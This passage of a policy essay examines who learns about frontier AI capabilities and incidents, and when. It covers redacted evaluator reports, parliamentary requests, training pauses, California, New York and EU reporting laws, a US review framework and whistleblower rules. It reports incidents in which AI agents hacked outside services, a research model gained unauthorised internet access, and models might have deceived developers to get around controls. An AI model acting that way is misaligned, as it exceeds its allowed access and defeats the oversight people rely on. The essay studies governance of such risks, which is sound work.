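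Security may be a reason for leaving out such examples, since they could show an intruder what the monitors miss. Even so, the public version looked more reassuring than the private one, as it had on the speed of research.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it, but did neither. On 15 October it announced better terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff would get company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. The November redactions show how much control a company keeps when it gives up its veto over conclusions but can still remove evidence.

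### A parliament asks to see the rest

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. The company refused a week later. Pip White (2026), who heads its British office, wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

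Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted the case against publication, but pointed out that it did not justify withholding the report from a committee that would not publish it. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne was asking only for a document that METR's staff had already written and read. That would weaken any objection from Anthropic that committees leak, as Vannevar Bush feared Congress would. Anthropic does have a better excuse than Bush in one respect, because Byrne's committee belongs to a foreign parliament.

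The British government has somewhat better access to laboratories' models than Parliament does. The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said in a written parliamentary answer on 3 December that Britain's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (*USA: Anthropic*, Reed and Elmore, 2026). Yet Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined in September to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. Both can be true if the institute tests most leading models and depends on each company's consent.

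### Pauses, and what they told competitors

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some AI training for two weeks after the July incident. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face and four other services, which the company did not name. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold at the time of the announcement. Competitors therefore learned of a leading rival's slowdown while they could still take advantage of it.

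OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November, describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It has since removed live internet access from frontier training and built a system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

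By the time that account appeared, a rival could no longer exploit the eleven lost days. The account also gives much more detail about containing a model than about improving one. Bostrom thought developers should share safety techniques freely unless doing so gave away other secrets, and sharing a fast off switch seems unlikely to do that.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to alignment projects. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that he wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's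 weights.

Rivals learned from this that Anthropic would lose at least six weeks, and thieves learned that it thought its weights needed better protection. The announcement also shows how quickly people can get the details of such news wrong. David Reed, the MP whose question Elmore answered, asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the *release* of its next model, but that model did not yet exist.

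Nobody has shown that a competitor sped up because of these pauses. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published the month after OpenAI's first announcement, treated the July incident as a reason for every company to slow down. Amodei's company nevertheless released a record-setting model in November. Competitive pressure and sincere alarm may both have played a role, and the timing is not enough to distinguish their effects.

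### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of its models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. Each developer must also publish a report on any new frontier model by the time it releases the model.

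The state learns about unreleased models through two kinds of report from developers. They send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents, and officials may pass individual reports to legislators.

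New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, including its duty to plan for risks from internal use. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will receive the reports.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, so a company could have to report a model while still training it. Most leading American developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. They promise to give the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report by the time they put a model on the European market. They also promise to report serious incidents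 promptly, and within five days if someone steals a model's weights. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these models since August 2026.

| Law | Unreleased models | Who receives the reports | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered through summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Safety plans, reports on released models, and anonymous incident totals from 2027 |
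| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Covered through safety plans and incident reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety plans and reports on released models |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Notice when a model crosses the threshold, if the company means to sell it in Europe | European Commission, through its AI Office | A list of the models, and summaries of safety documents where necessary |

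A laboratory that built AGI and never sold it could meet much of these requirements while telling the public nothing. The European law largely excludes models that a company uses only for its internal processes. California would receive a summary of such a model's risks, but the developer itself would have assessed them. None of the three laws requires a company to announce a milestone.

Developers might not have to report even a serious accident. California counts loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and the July hack hurt nobody. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents might meet that description, but a company's lawyers could dispute nearly every part of it.

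Companies also keep their own standards alongside the legal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets legal obligations such as the EU's. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal computing thresholds. To know whether OpenAI considers a model dangerous, a reader therefore has to check which framework the company is applying.

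British legislators could not point to any equivalent duties in their own country. In the September letter about the July incident, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

A US federal law might add to the state rules or replace them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a leaked Anthropic draft would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing no law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Embedded evaluators would address the largest gap in the existing laws because they would see models that a company never intended to release.

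### What the White House sees

An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which the US government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

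Losing its best products for nineteen days is a heavy penalty for a company, so other laboratories had good reason to treat the voluntary framework as compulsory. The episode also gave companies a reason to keep models internal. The framework schedules reviews by counting back from a release date, so a model without one may never be reviewed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government has fixed this, because it was still keeping the framework secret in November.

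The arrangement informs only the executive branch. Congress has no guarantee of seeing the tests, though it could demand access. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. Engel got his tour of the bomb plants in 1945 because he could threaten their budget. Today's laboratories get most of their money from private sources, so a subpoena is the closest thing legislators have to that threat.

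Investors have a stronger claim to information than legislators do. Securities law required Anthropic to describe its business before selling shares, and the figure of over 90% for Claude's code came from that filing. China may also hear of some accidents early, because the White House has, according to Amodei, taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If the hotline works, the Chinese government could learn of an escaped AI before most Americans do. There would be good reasons to tell it, since a government that sees an unexplained cyberattack may assume the attack was deliberate.

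### Employees who speak up

When a company misstates what its systems can do, its employees may be the only people able to contradict it, but they have not always been free to do so. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. It ended this practice in 2024 after the press reported it.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on what the company has done about the complaint.

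These provisions do not cover an engineer on another team who happens upon something alarming, though California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of lawbreaking. They also do not cover anyone who goes to a journalist. For example, SB 53 does not protect the sources for the 2026 Axios report on Anthropic and OpenAI employees who feared their companies' unreleased models.

European law is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and it also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But most of the staff who train the leading models work in the United States.

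Secrecy within a company also weakens these protections. A safety researcher cannot report a dangerous model without knowing that it exists. If a company confines a project to a few dozen people, as Kokotajlo expects, there are fewer possible whistleblowers and each is easier to identify. An anonymous channel does little to hide someone's identity when only five people have access to the evidence.

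### Who learns what, and when

| Audience | What it learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on a project | What the system can do, and the methods they need for their own work | As the work happens |
| Evaluators inside a company, such as METR at Anthropic | Internal data, private reports and staff views | During development, if the company agrees |
| Rival laboratories | Public announcements, rumours and what former employees tell them | Sometimes before the announcement |
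| Foreign governments | The same, plus whatever their spies obtain | Unknown, and possibly during development |
| US executive | The capabilities of models that companies plan to release | Up to 30 days before release |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risk from internal use, and critical incidents | Every three months, and within 15 days of an incident |
| European Commission | That a model has crossed the threshold, then a safety report | Within two weeks, then by the time of sale in Europe |
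| Congress and the British Parliament | Mostly what the public learns | On publication, unless a company or a subpoena provides more |
| Outside scientists | Released models and redacted reports | At release, or months after an internal assessment |
| The public | Released models, selected achievements and some accidents | Weeks to months after the capability exists, or never |
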